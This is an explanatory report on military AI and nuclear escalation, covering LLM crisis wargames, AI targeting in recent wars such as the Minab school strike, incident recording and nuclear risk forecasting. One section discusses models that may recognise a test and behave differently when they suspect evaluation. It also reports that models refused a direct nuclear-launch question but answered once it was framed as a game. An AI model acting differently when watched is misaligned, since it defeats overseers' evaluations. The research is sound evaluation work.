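If small changes can make a model more aggressive, others may make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested such changes by rerunning the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game ten times for each one, using a small model, Mistral-7B.

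| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness (temperature 0.5) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness (temperature 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Not much lower | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

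Making the model write down a plan to avoid escalation had much more effect than telling it about escalation, which did little. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are not enough to support that conclusion. They picked Mistral as a hard case, expecting it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its starting score of 6.37 was well below GPT-4's 9.78 and GPT-3.5's 20.87 in the same scenario, so Mistral may have been a fairly easy case. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but the ten unmodified games had included only about six in total.

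The effect of randomness may not carry over to other models. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its likeliest output. If a model facing two choices picks one with probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it picks that choice with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.5$, a strike that had a 10 per cent chance falls to about 1 per cent, but one that had a 60 per cent chance rises to 69 per cent. This is a simplification, because real models generate text word by word, but it suggests that lowering the temperature makes rare strikes rarer and frequent ones more frequent. Mistral's violent actions were rare, so a lower temperature should reduce them.

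Touchent found that some models launched less often when prompted in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped launching altogether when its side was already winning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent. The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, mostly because they launched almost every time in any language.

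The Japanese result matters more as a warning about testing, since defence ministries are unlikely to switch languages to make a model less escalatory. Both of Jensen and colleagues' benchmarks used only English. A government that consults the same models in Russian or Urdu may get different advice, and these benchmarks give little indication of whether it would be more or less escalatory.

A calming instruction may also fail in a real crisis. In the 2026 benchmark, telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4. Officials in a nuclear crisis would probably include similar statements in their briefings. Nobody has tested whether Elbaum and Panter's instruction still works when the rest of the prompt sounds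 like an emergency.

A lower escalation score isn't always better, either. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they took territory from it. But Payne's measure of success is also flawed. It counts a state that wins a province after using nuclear weapons as the victor, even though a state that loses the province without a nuclear war may be better off.

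### Playing a leader and advising one

Governments mostly want language models to advise, but in the studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, the models acted as governments and nobody could overrule them. Some of the findings may still apply to models that advise. A model that never considers a concession when it plays a president may also omit concessions from the options it gives a real one. But the rates of nuclear use don't apply, because officers often reject a machine's recommendation and a president has colleagues, allies and voters to think about.

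The outcomes also depend on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the crisis lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. When Claude played itself, one side won by the seventh turn, after nuclear use. A real government using an AI adviser would face people, or people advised by another model, and Payne didn't test either.

The benchmarks are closer to real advice because the model has to make a recommendation. However, it answers a single question each time, and the exercise ends before anybody reacts. A human adviser would ask for more intelligence, suggest a private message to the rival, or change the advice after hearing an objection. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their format isn't meant to reproduce how anyone uses these models.

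None of these studies compared the two roles directly, though doing so would be fairly easy. Researchers could give the same model the same crisis and the same options, making it the leader in half the runs and an adviser in the other half. GPT-5.2's results differed between the two roles, but so did the rules, options and rivals, so the effect of the role can't be isolated.

Advice can also affect a decision even when it is rejected. If software lists a nuclear threat among five options, an official may reject it but then see a conventional strike as moderate by comparison. In the 2026 benchmark the models recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, so this may be the more realistic danger. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give officials lists with and without the extreme option and compare their choices among the rest.

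### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realizes that the crisis is invented. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. That may have worked on 2023 models, but a stronger model would easily notice that countries with names like Red and Purple are fictional.

Recognizing a simulation could distort the results in either direction. A model trained to avoid harm might suspect a safety test and behave more peacefully than it would in service. Or it might decide that nobody can get hurt and play to win. Touchent's experience gives some support to the second possibility. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once he presented the decision as a move in an academic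 game. This shows that the label changes whether a model will answer, but not that the models would act differently in a crisis they believed to be real.

Lamparth and colleagues found no such sensitivity in older models. Reminding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the simulated players were only role-playing as military decision-makers didn't measurably change the results. But the models had already been told that they were simulating a wargame, so this was a weak test of whether recognizing a simulation affects their behavior.

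None of these studies measured how often models identified the scenario as a possible test. Researchers could search the models' written reasoning for statements to that effect, then compare the choices in those runs with the choices in the others. This would miss cases where a model identified a possible test but didn't write it down. Researchers could also vary the realism of the documents, from an obvious board game to a convincing intelligence file, and check whether the choices change. Jensen and colleagues' benchmarks add some realism by using real countries such as North Korea, but their multiple-choice questions still look like a test.

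The strongest models available in December 2026 seem to have no published crisis tests. The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with more capable ones. The later models might be more consistent, more restrained or better at recognising a test, but the older results are a poor basis for guessing which.

Jensen and colleagues want independent evaluators to test the complete system as deployed, including its standing instructions, documents and tools. For a system that advises officers in a crisis, evaluators would simulate the same emergency many times in the language those officers use, with survival at stake and a deadline approaching, and count how often the advice changed.

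## What recent wars show

Wars test military AI against real enemies, which simulated crises can't do. Armed forces have used AI in at least four recent conflicts: Russia's war on Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran from February to April 2026. Much more is publicly known about how AI helped find targets than about whether it changed relations between states.

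### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

American officers used the Maven Smart System to combine radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted messages into a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven could also rank targets, match each one with a unit and a weapon, and draw up a new list within minutes of a strike. Some of this description comes from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who was speaking at a conference run by Palantir, the company that makes Maven, and had little reason to dwell on failures there.

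The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans made every final decision to fire. He did not name the systems, according to DefenseScoop. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says only that AI "seemingly enabled" the pace of the strikes.

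The official totals allow a rough check. The table uses reports of more than 1,000 targets on the first day and a White House count that Klare cites. It also uses two fact sheets from CENTCOM, the American command that ran the campaign: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
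|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | About 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14–29 | About 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | About 2,000 | 220 |

After the first day, American forces struck fewer than 500 targets a day, while Steckler's official said Maven could process 5,000. The comparison is loose because "processing" may mean only spotting an object, but it suggests that a shortage of identified targets did not limit the campaign. The number of available aircraft and weapons and a dwindling supply of worthwhile targets are more likely to have done so. The Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* estimates that the United States may need three years or more to rebuild its stocks of several critical weapons.

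AI that identifies more targets will lead to more strikes only while a force has weapons to spare, which qualifies Shereshevsky's worry about AI multiplying strikes. An army with tens of thousands of cheap drones might be able to use a much longer target list.

Claims about how much labour AI saves in targeting vary widely. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003, a hundredfold reduction. According to Rudaw, Palantir's technology chief said that a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, a reduction in labour of roughly 650 to 1,300 times. The two claims may cover different tasks, but the larger one comes from the company that sells the software.

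### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry (Defense One, 2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, which reported that some American analysts later noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed a military site. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations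 too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, CNN's sources added that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that other officials blame people, and Klare notes that officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. An old record led the software to a wrong result, which people then accepted, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. An assessor needs to know whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

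Defense One argues that Maven let forces pick targets faster than people could check them. But forces also made such mistakes without it. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. In 2015, American forces in Ramadi mistook a child for an "unknown heavy object", as The New York Times found in a Pentagon archive. At Minab, Maven failed to prevent a familiar kind of error. It may also have made the error more likely, but one strike isn't enough evidence to establish that.

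The United States chose when to begin the war, and its record of the site at Minab had been wrong for about a decade. Any pressure to skip a check on the first day therefore came mostly from its own plan and organisation, not from Iran's speed. This fits the Federation of American Scientists' account of how institutions use up the time that AI saves.

The strategic danger of a targeting error depends heavily on whom it hits and when. The Minab strike killed far more people than the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but it probably had less effect on relations between states. Iran was already under attack and had ample reason to retaliate. The United States and China were at peace in 1999, and the embassy bombing caused a crisis between the two nuclear powers.

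CENTCOM received the inquiry's findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by late October, so much of this account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own offices.

### How the war with Iran spread

Iran could not match American air power, so it put pressure on shipping, energy markets and the Gulf states. The Modern War Institute reports that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 81 per cent within a day of the first strikes. Iran did this with mines, missiles, drones and threats, and neither side needed AI for this part of the war. The Houthis in Yemen had used similar means to drive ships away from the Red Sea from late 2023.

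Attacks on data centres are a more plausible link between AI and a wider war. Modern War Institute cites reports that Iranian strikes affected sites linked to Amazon's cloud business in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, according to RUSI, though neither source says that the damaged sites hosted it. If armed forces rely on commercial data centres, a rival has a reason to attack them, even in countries that are not fighting, so AI could widen a war even if its advice were perfect.

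### Ukraine

Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation software to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* credits it with helping long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022, but does not give the number of targets. Ukrainian forces also use the Delta system to gather and share intelligence.

A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This claim is more believable than a boast would be because vendors have little reason to admit weaknesses. The same article cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These results date from before Maven was combined with the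 language model Claude in late 2024, so they may understate what it can do now.

Russia invaded Ukraine for political reasons, not because of AI. AI is more likely to have had a strategic effect at Kherson, where Russia's army was losing ground in autumn 2022. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said that there had been a genuine risk that autumn that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. If AI helped Ukraine to advance, it may have raised the nuclear risk by working well, and a list of software failures would not include that possibility.

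How much the software contributed is unknown. The strikes around Kherson also needed American rocket launchers, and the advance needed soldiers. To measure the software's share, a researcher would have to find out which strikes Ukraine could not have made in time without it.

### Gaza

Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. The Belfer Center describes the result as high-precision targeting, but Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for analysts.

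If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One person could check the whole list at that speed in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

By Israeli military counts, Israeli forces struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. The daily rate was about four times as high in 2023. Software does not explain all of that increase, because Hamas's attack of 7 October had changed Israel's aims and its tolerance for civilian deaths.

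The war in Gaza spread, and the Houthis presented their attacks on shipping as support for the Palestinians. AI may have contributed to the spread if the additional targets it produced led to more destruction, which then drew in other groups. But Israel had the bombs and the political will to destroy as much without the software, and might have hit the same districts with less information.

### India and Pakistan

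The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the most relevant of the four cases because both sides had nuclear weapons, but the evidence about AI is the thinnest. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

The Indian government credited Akashteer, its new air-defence network, with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles. The government owns the system and wants to deter the next attack, so it has two reasons to exaggerate. A count of false alarms would be more useful for judging escalation risk than a count of interceptions.

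India waited 11 days to respond to the attack at Uri in 2016, 12 days after Pulwama in 2019 and 15 days after Pahalgam in 2025. These intervals show no sign that AI sped up the decision to use force, which would be expected to shorten them. Three cases can't rule out a small effect, however, and governments also delay for diplomacy and surprise. If AI shortened any decisions, it more likely did so after 7 May, when drones were in the air and officers had minutes to identify them.

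### Tracing a decision

To find out whether AI changed a decision to fight, a historian would start with the date of the decision. If a president approved a war in January and first saw a plan based on AI targeting in February, the plan cannot have caused the approval. If the president saw the plan first, the historian would look for what it changed, such as a forecast that the war would be shorter or kill fewer people.

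Only some evidence would help. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that AI changed the decision and $E$ a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

News that Maven sped up targeting would be about as likely whether or not AI had influenced the president, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the news barely changes the probability of $H$. Meeting minutes showing that the president approved the war because AI could find a thousand targets on the first day might be ten times as likely if $H$ were true as if it were false. They would raise a 10 per cent belief in $H$ to about 53 per cent. Nearly all the public evidence about the four wars is of the first, weaker kind.

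The same method works for escalation. For each step, a researcher would need to know what the rival did, how long the reply took, what the software recommended, and what options officers would have had without it. A three-minute reply is evidence that AI made a difference only if the older procedure would have taken longer and led to a different choice.

AI's effect on how a war ends is harder to trace because many parties have to agree. The Modern War Institute argues that ending the Iran war involved uranium enrichment, sanctions, shipping and Iran's allied militias, and that hitting more targets could not settle any of these issues. It also considers it unsurprising that the United States could hit Iran and that Iran could do harm in return. In Lindsay's bargaining model, fighting can bring rivals to a settlement by correcting their beliefs about who would win. If neither government learned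 much from the strikes, making them faster would not have brought a settlement much closer.

### Comparing similar crises

A RUSI guest commentary contrasts the 2026 campaign, which it calls "AI-accelerated", with the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran responded to the 2025 attack by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting soon stopped. The 2026 fighting went on for weeks and closed most of the Strait of Hormuz to trade.

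AI does not explain that difference well, because the United States already had it in 2025. Klare reports that Maven had incorporated Claude in late 2024, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that it had 20,000 active users by 2025. The main change was the aim, which grew from striking three nuclear sites in 2025 to attacking Iran's whole security apparatus. AI may still have made the larger aim look achievable, so analysts have reason to trace the planning as well as compare the results.

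Studying more wars of this kind won't easily exclude the other causes. Even with only four possible influences on escalation (AI, long-range missiles, cheap drones and ambitious political aims), each either present or absent, there are 16 combinations. Four wars can cover at most four of these, and AI was present in all four wars here, so the group includes no war without AI for comparison.

Studying only wars also biases the sample against the view that AI can help keep a crisis from escalating. If better warning software led a government to conclude in 2025 that a rival's exercise was harmless, and no war followed, the sample would leave that case out.

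A better comparison would use incidents instead of wars. Maven reached American commands at different times. One army corps first tried it in 2020, and every combatant command had licences by early 2026. Researchers with access could collect routine incidents, such as a foreign aircraft flying close to a ship, and compare how quickly and forcefully each command responded before and after it received Maven. Commands that did not yet have it would help researchers separate Maven's effect from other changes in those years. One weakness is that the commands facing the most danger may have adopted it first. But there are hundreds of such incidents for every war, and most end quietly, so the comparison would also capture the steadying effects.

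### The missing case

UNIDIR's Robin Geiss warned in October 2026 that fast and opaque AI raises the risk of error, miscalculation and "therefore of unintended escalation", as Global Issues reports. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at a UN meeting in June had voiced similar concerns. The four wars support Geiss's point about speed, and Minab partly supports his point about error. There is no public case of a state misreading an error by a rival's AI and escalating as a result.

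That absence is only mildly reassuring, because none of these wars put two major nuclear powers with mature military AI against each other. Iran, Ukraine and Hamas had no nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan did, but they fought for only four days, and their AI was new or played a marginal role. The United States and Israel also had such an advantage in the air that their officers could usually wait before acting. The feared interaction between two fast automated defences remains untested, as does the use of AI to hunt for a rival's second-strike forces.

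### What an incident record needs

A shared record of incidents would let researchers study these links without waiting for a larger war. Press reports about Minab are unusually detailed, but the information they still lack indicates what each entry should include.

| Entry | What is public about Minab | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data used, and its age | The main database was about a decade out of date | Whether the fault began before the software ran |
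| Software version and exact output | Maven recommended the site, according to Bloomberg's sources | Whether other users have the same fault |
| Warnings, and who saw them | Staff ignored prompts to re-check, according to CNN's sources | Whether to change the display or the rules |
| Time and depth of human review | Almost nothing | Whether officers judged the advice or waved it through |
| Recommendations made and rejected | Only the number of targets struck | How often the system errs |
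| How the rival read the event | Public statements only | Whether the error changed relations between states |

The record has to cover information that did not reach the decision as well as information that did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that an analyst's note identified the building as a school, but the people choosing targets never saw it because the systems were not connected. A log of Maven's output alone would make the case look like a simple database error. The version of the system also matters because these systems change quickly. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic, which makes Claude, and recruited OpenAI and others to take over its role, so "Maven" may soon refer to a rather different system.

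Famous errors are a poor guide to how common errors are. An armed force could estimate its error rate by auditing a random sample of its targets. If auditors checked 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found three mistakes, the error rate would probably lie between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, or roughly 27 to 375 targets. Finding out whether AI had raised the error rate would take a larger audit. Auditors would need to check about 2,300 strikes made with AI and 2,300 made without it to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one.

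Near misses matter most for assessing strategic effects, but each of the two governments involved would know only part of what happened. One might log a software fault that switched on a targeting radar for forty seconds. Its rival might log an unexplained radar lock and an order to prepare to fire. Neither entry looks alarming on its own. Each government could give a trusted third party only the time, place and type of event, keeping the software and the cause secret. The third party could match the two lists to find out how often one side's malfunction had looked to the other like the start of an attack.

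## Can the risk be forecast in numbers?

Without a matched record of near misses to count, forecasters have to rely mostly on judgement to put a number on the risk of war. Skilled forecasters do well on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a leader will lose office, but wars between major powers are so rare that nobody can yet tell whether the same skill extends to them.

### Where the numbers come from

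Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for present conditions. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked how likely China was to take military action causing at least five deaths in disputed territory before 2028. The forecasters began with China's past border clashes, then weighed recent events, such as troop withdrawals on the Indian border and Russia's poor results in Ukraine, and settled on 27 per cent.

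Base rates help much less with an event that has never happened, because the choice of formula can double the estimate. Laplace's rule estimates the annual probability as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ events in $n$ years. Eighty years without a nuclear war between major powers gives 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. A common alternative, $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$, gives 0.6 per cent.

Researchers can also ask experts directly, a method called elicitation. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score their accuracy. The Good Judgment Project competed in one run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, and its most accurate participants became known as "superforecasters". Prediction platforms such as Metaculus keep a running record of each user's accuracy. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* presents estimates of nuclear risk in 2022 from a team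 of the platform's best forecasters, recruited after Russia's invasion.

Most of the evidence for these forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, as Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Studies of longer forecasts have mostly used easier subjects with plenty of data, such as economic growth.

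### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives event $i$ the probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ forecasts is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts for one year.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
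| Two rival navies hold talks | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| A state stops answering its hotline | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| A warship fires on a foreign aircraft | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The average is about 0.047. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

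which is lowest when $q = p$. But the penalty for a mistake about a rare event is tiny. If the annual risk of war is 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.2 per cent, the error adds only 0.000064 to the expected score. A forecaster could understate the risk of war fivefold and still top the table by being slightly better on elections. Someone who always says zero gets a perfect score until the war starts. A logarithmic score would give that person an infinite penalty, but only once there had been a war.

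Some well-known warnings can't be scored for accuracy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, and AI Frontiers attributes the change partly to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. After the Cuban missile crisis, the clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight. The setting doesn't correspond to a probability or a date, so no later event could show that it was wrong.

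### Twenty quiet years

If the annual risk of a war is 1 per cent, the chance of twenty years without one is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. If the annual risk is 0.2 per cent, the chance is $0.998^{20}$, or about 96 per cent. Someone who at first thought the two rates equally likely should, after twenty peaceful years, think the lower one only 54 per cent likely. The lower rate would become twenty times as likely as the higher only after about 370 peaceful years.

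Old forecasts of rare events are hard to judge. In 2005, the Lugar Survey asked 79 specialists in proliferation and national security about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The median answer was 20 per cent, and no attack came. A decade without an attack was only about 1.2 times as likely under a forecast of 2 per cent as under one of 20 per cent (0.98 divided by 0.80). The specialists may well have overestimated the risk, but one decade is too little evidence to tell.

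### What forecasters have been asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Two years later it worked with Open Nuclear Network on a study by Williams and colleagues, the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on it. The table also includes the Lugar Survey and a 1997 survey that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

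| Year | Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% |
| | | 23 non-experts | 30% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 12 experts on catastrophic risk | 3.4% |
| | | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% |
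| | | 41 superforecasters | 1% |
| | | 401 members of the public | 10% |

The later surveys asked about much larger disasters, so their lower medians don't show that experts have become less worried. Spread over the years to 2045, the experts' 5 per cent comes to about 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Twenty years without such a disaster would provide little evidence about which rate is more accurate.

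The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In 2024 the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. Few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and the survey was only in English, so people who know the Russian, Chinese or Korean governments from the inside had little influence on the result.

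Because nobody can score these forecasts before 2045, Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's answer. The third of experts who guessed worst gave a median forecast of 25 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe, compared with 2 per cent for the third who guessed best. The second group's forecasts may still be no more accurate, because people tend to assume that others share their views. An expert with an unusual forecast is therefore likely to misjudge the median, even if that forecast is right.

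The Carnegie Endowment found far wider disagreement when it asked 36 experts and skilled forecasters about specific crises. Its three workshops in 2024 covered American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China, each set in 2029 and starting with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of crossing each of five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. In one scenario involving China, one participant's answers implied about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the last threshold, while another's implied roughly one in $10^{21}$.

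Much of that gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Lowering the probability of each of five steps from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the combined probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion. The result also depends heavily on how forecasts are combined. The ordinary average of the two extreme answers is about 4.5 per cent, while their geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is about one in a hundred billion.

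None of these surveys estimates how much military AI changes the chance of war. That estimate would be the most useful forecast for deciding how much governments should worry about military AI in general. In its 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists looks for policies that would work in several possible futures for AI instead of predicting a single one.

Wehsener and colleagues asked whether the United States or China would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by the start of 2028, for tasks that included selecting targets and cleaning up noisy signals. Metaculus's professional forecasters gave a median probability of 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

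Those figures are higher for the United States than for China, although the forecasters thought China more likely to adopt the technology because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace. Secrecy explains the difference, since an event counted only if credible public reports confirmed it by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 per cent chance of adoption and a 35 per cent chance that the public would find out, which multiply to 21 per cent. For China, the same forecaster gave 70 and 15 per cent, which multiply to about 10 per cent.

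### Looking back at a forecast from 2018

Geist and Lohn (2018) looked ahead to 2040 in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* RAND had held three workshops for AI researchers and nuclear specialists in 2017, with 15 to 19 participants each. Eight years later, some of Geist and Lohn's expectations can be compared with events.

| Expectation in 2018 | As of December 2026 |
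|---|---|
| By 2040 AI could advise on at least some parts of escalation decisions | The technology arrived early. Armed forces use language models in planning and targeting, but there is no public case of a leader relying on one for a nuclear decision |
| By 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than people do | Unclear. Models play crisis games, but researchers have mostly measured how much they escalate, not how well they play |
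| The United States is unlikely to let AI control its launchers directly | Holds, on public evidence |
| Enemies will be able to deceive AI for a long time | Holds |
| Fear of AI that tracks missile launchers could destabilise relations before the technology works | Plausible. Fear of American conventional weapons probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up, but AI's share is unknown |

Geist and Lohn have a respectable forecasting record. They also saw that AI advice could matter even if the AI had no connection to the weapons, which remains one of the main concerns.

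The tracking problem shows why they doubted that the technology would fully work by 2040. In RAND's model, even if an attacker knew exactly where a mobile launcher was, the launcher could move while the missile was in flight, and better image recognition doesn't remove that delay. Covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by.

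The workshops also discussed political scenarios. In one, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia collapsed and Russia gained a significant advantage in strategic nuclear weapons by the early 2030s. The treaty expired in February 2026, but Russia has not gained such an advantage. In another, China gradually built up its arsenal to parity with both countries. China is expanding its arsenal but remains far from parity. These scenarios were prompts for discussion, so they should not be judged as predictions by Geist and Lohn.

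The paper is much harder to judge as a forecast, because it gives no probabilities. It calls an AI adviser by 2040 a "reasonable" expectation, which could mean a probability of 50 per cent or 90 per cent. The participants broadly agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040, but no event could contradict a claim about potential. If they had given a 25 per cent chance that an American command would use AI to draft military options by 2025, someone could have scored that forecast by now.

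### Forecasting the steps before a war

Because wars are rare, forecasters can instead predict precursors, which are events that tend to come before a war and happen more often. Suppose one theory puts the annual chance of a serious naval clash at 50 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. These estimates differ by a factor of five, as did the 1 and 0.2 per cent in the earlier example. The chance of five years without a clash would be 3 per cent under the first theory and 59 per cent under the second. Five years of data on precursors can therefore distinguish between such theories far better than twenty years without a war.

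Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters gave a 19 per cent chance of an air or naval incident with military casualties between the United States and China before 2028. They didn't go higher partly because drone use is growing, and shooting down a drone causes no casualties and so wouldn't count. This is a weakness in using such an incident as a precursor, because if both navies replaced crewed aircraft with drones and began shooting at each other's every month, the forecast event could become less likely while the relationship got worse. A second question about drone losses would help detect this.

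Even after an event, it can be hard to decide whether a definition covers it. The same forecasters argued at length about whether to include the deadly 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley in the base rate, because public reports didn't establish whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of actual control, the de facto border. Williams and colleagues asked about conflicts with more than 500 military-related deaths in a year. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 probably fell well short of that threshold, though it was serious enough to frighten both governments.

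Nuclear alerts may be a better precursor. States have raised their alert levels in past crises, so forecasters have some past cases to use. The estimates in Carnegie's workshops implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an adversary's first alert would come before the crisis had killed 100 people. A forecaster could ask whether a state will raise its nuclear alert level within a year of a rival announcing a new AI surveillance system. Several such questions might resolve over a decade.

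A forecaster who estimates the chance of a precursor to war, such as a naval clash, still has to estimate how often such clashes lead to war, and that estimate remains hard to check.

### If AI enters early warning

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of nuclear war by 2045 if AI enters early-warning systems by 2030, and the chance if it doesn't. These have to fit together. If $W$ is the war and $A$ the adoption of AI, then

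$$P(W) = P(A)\,P(W \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(W \mid \text{not } A).$$

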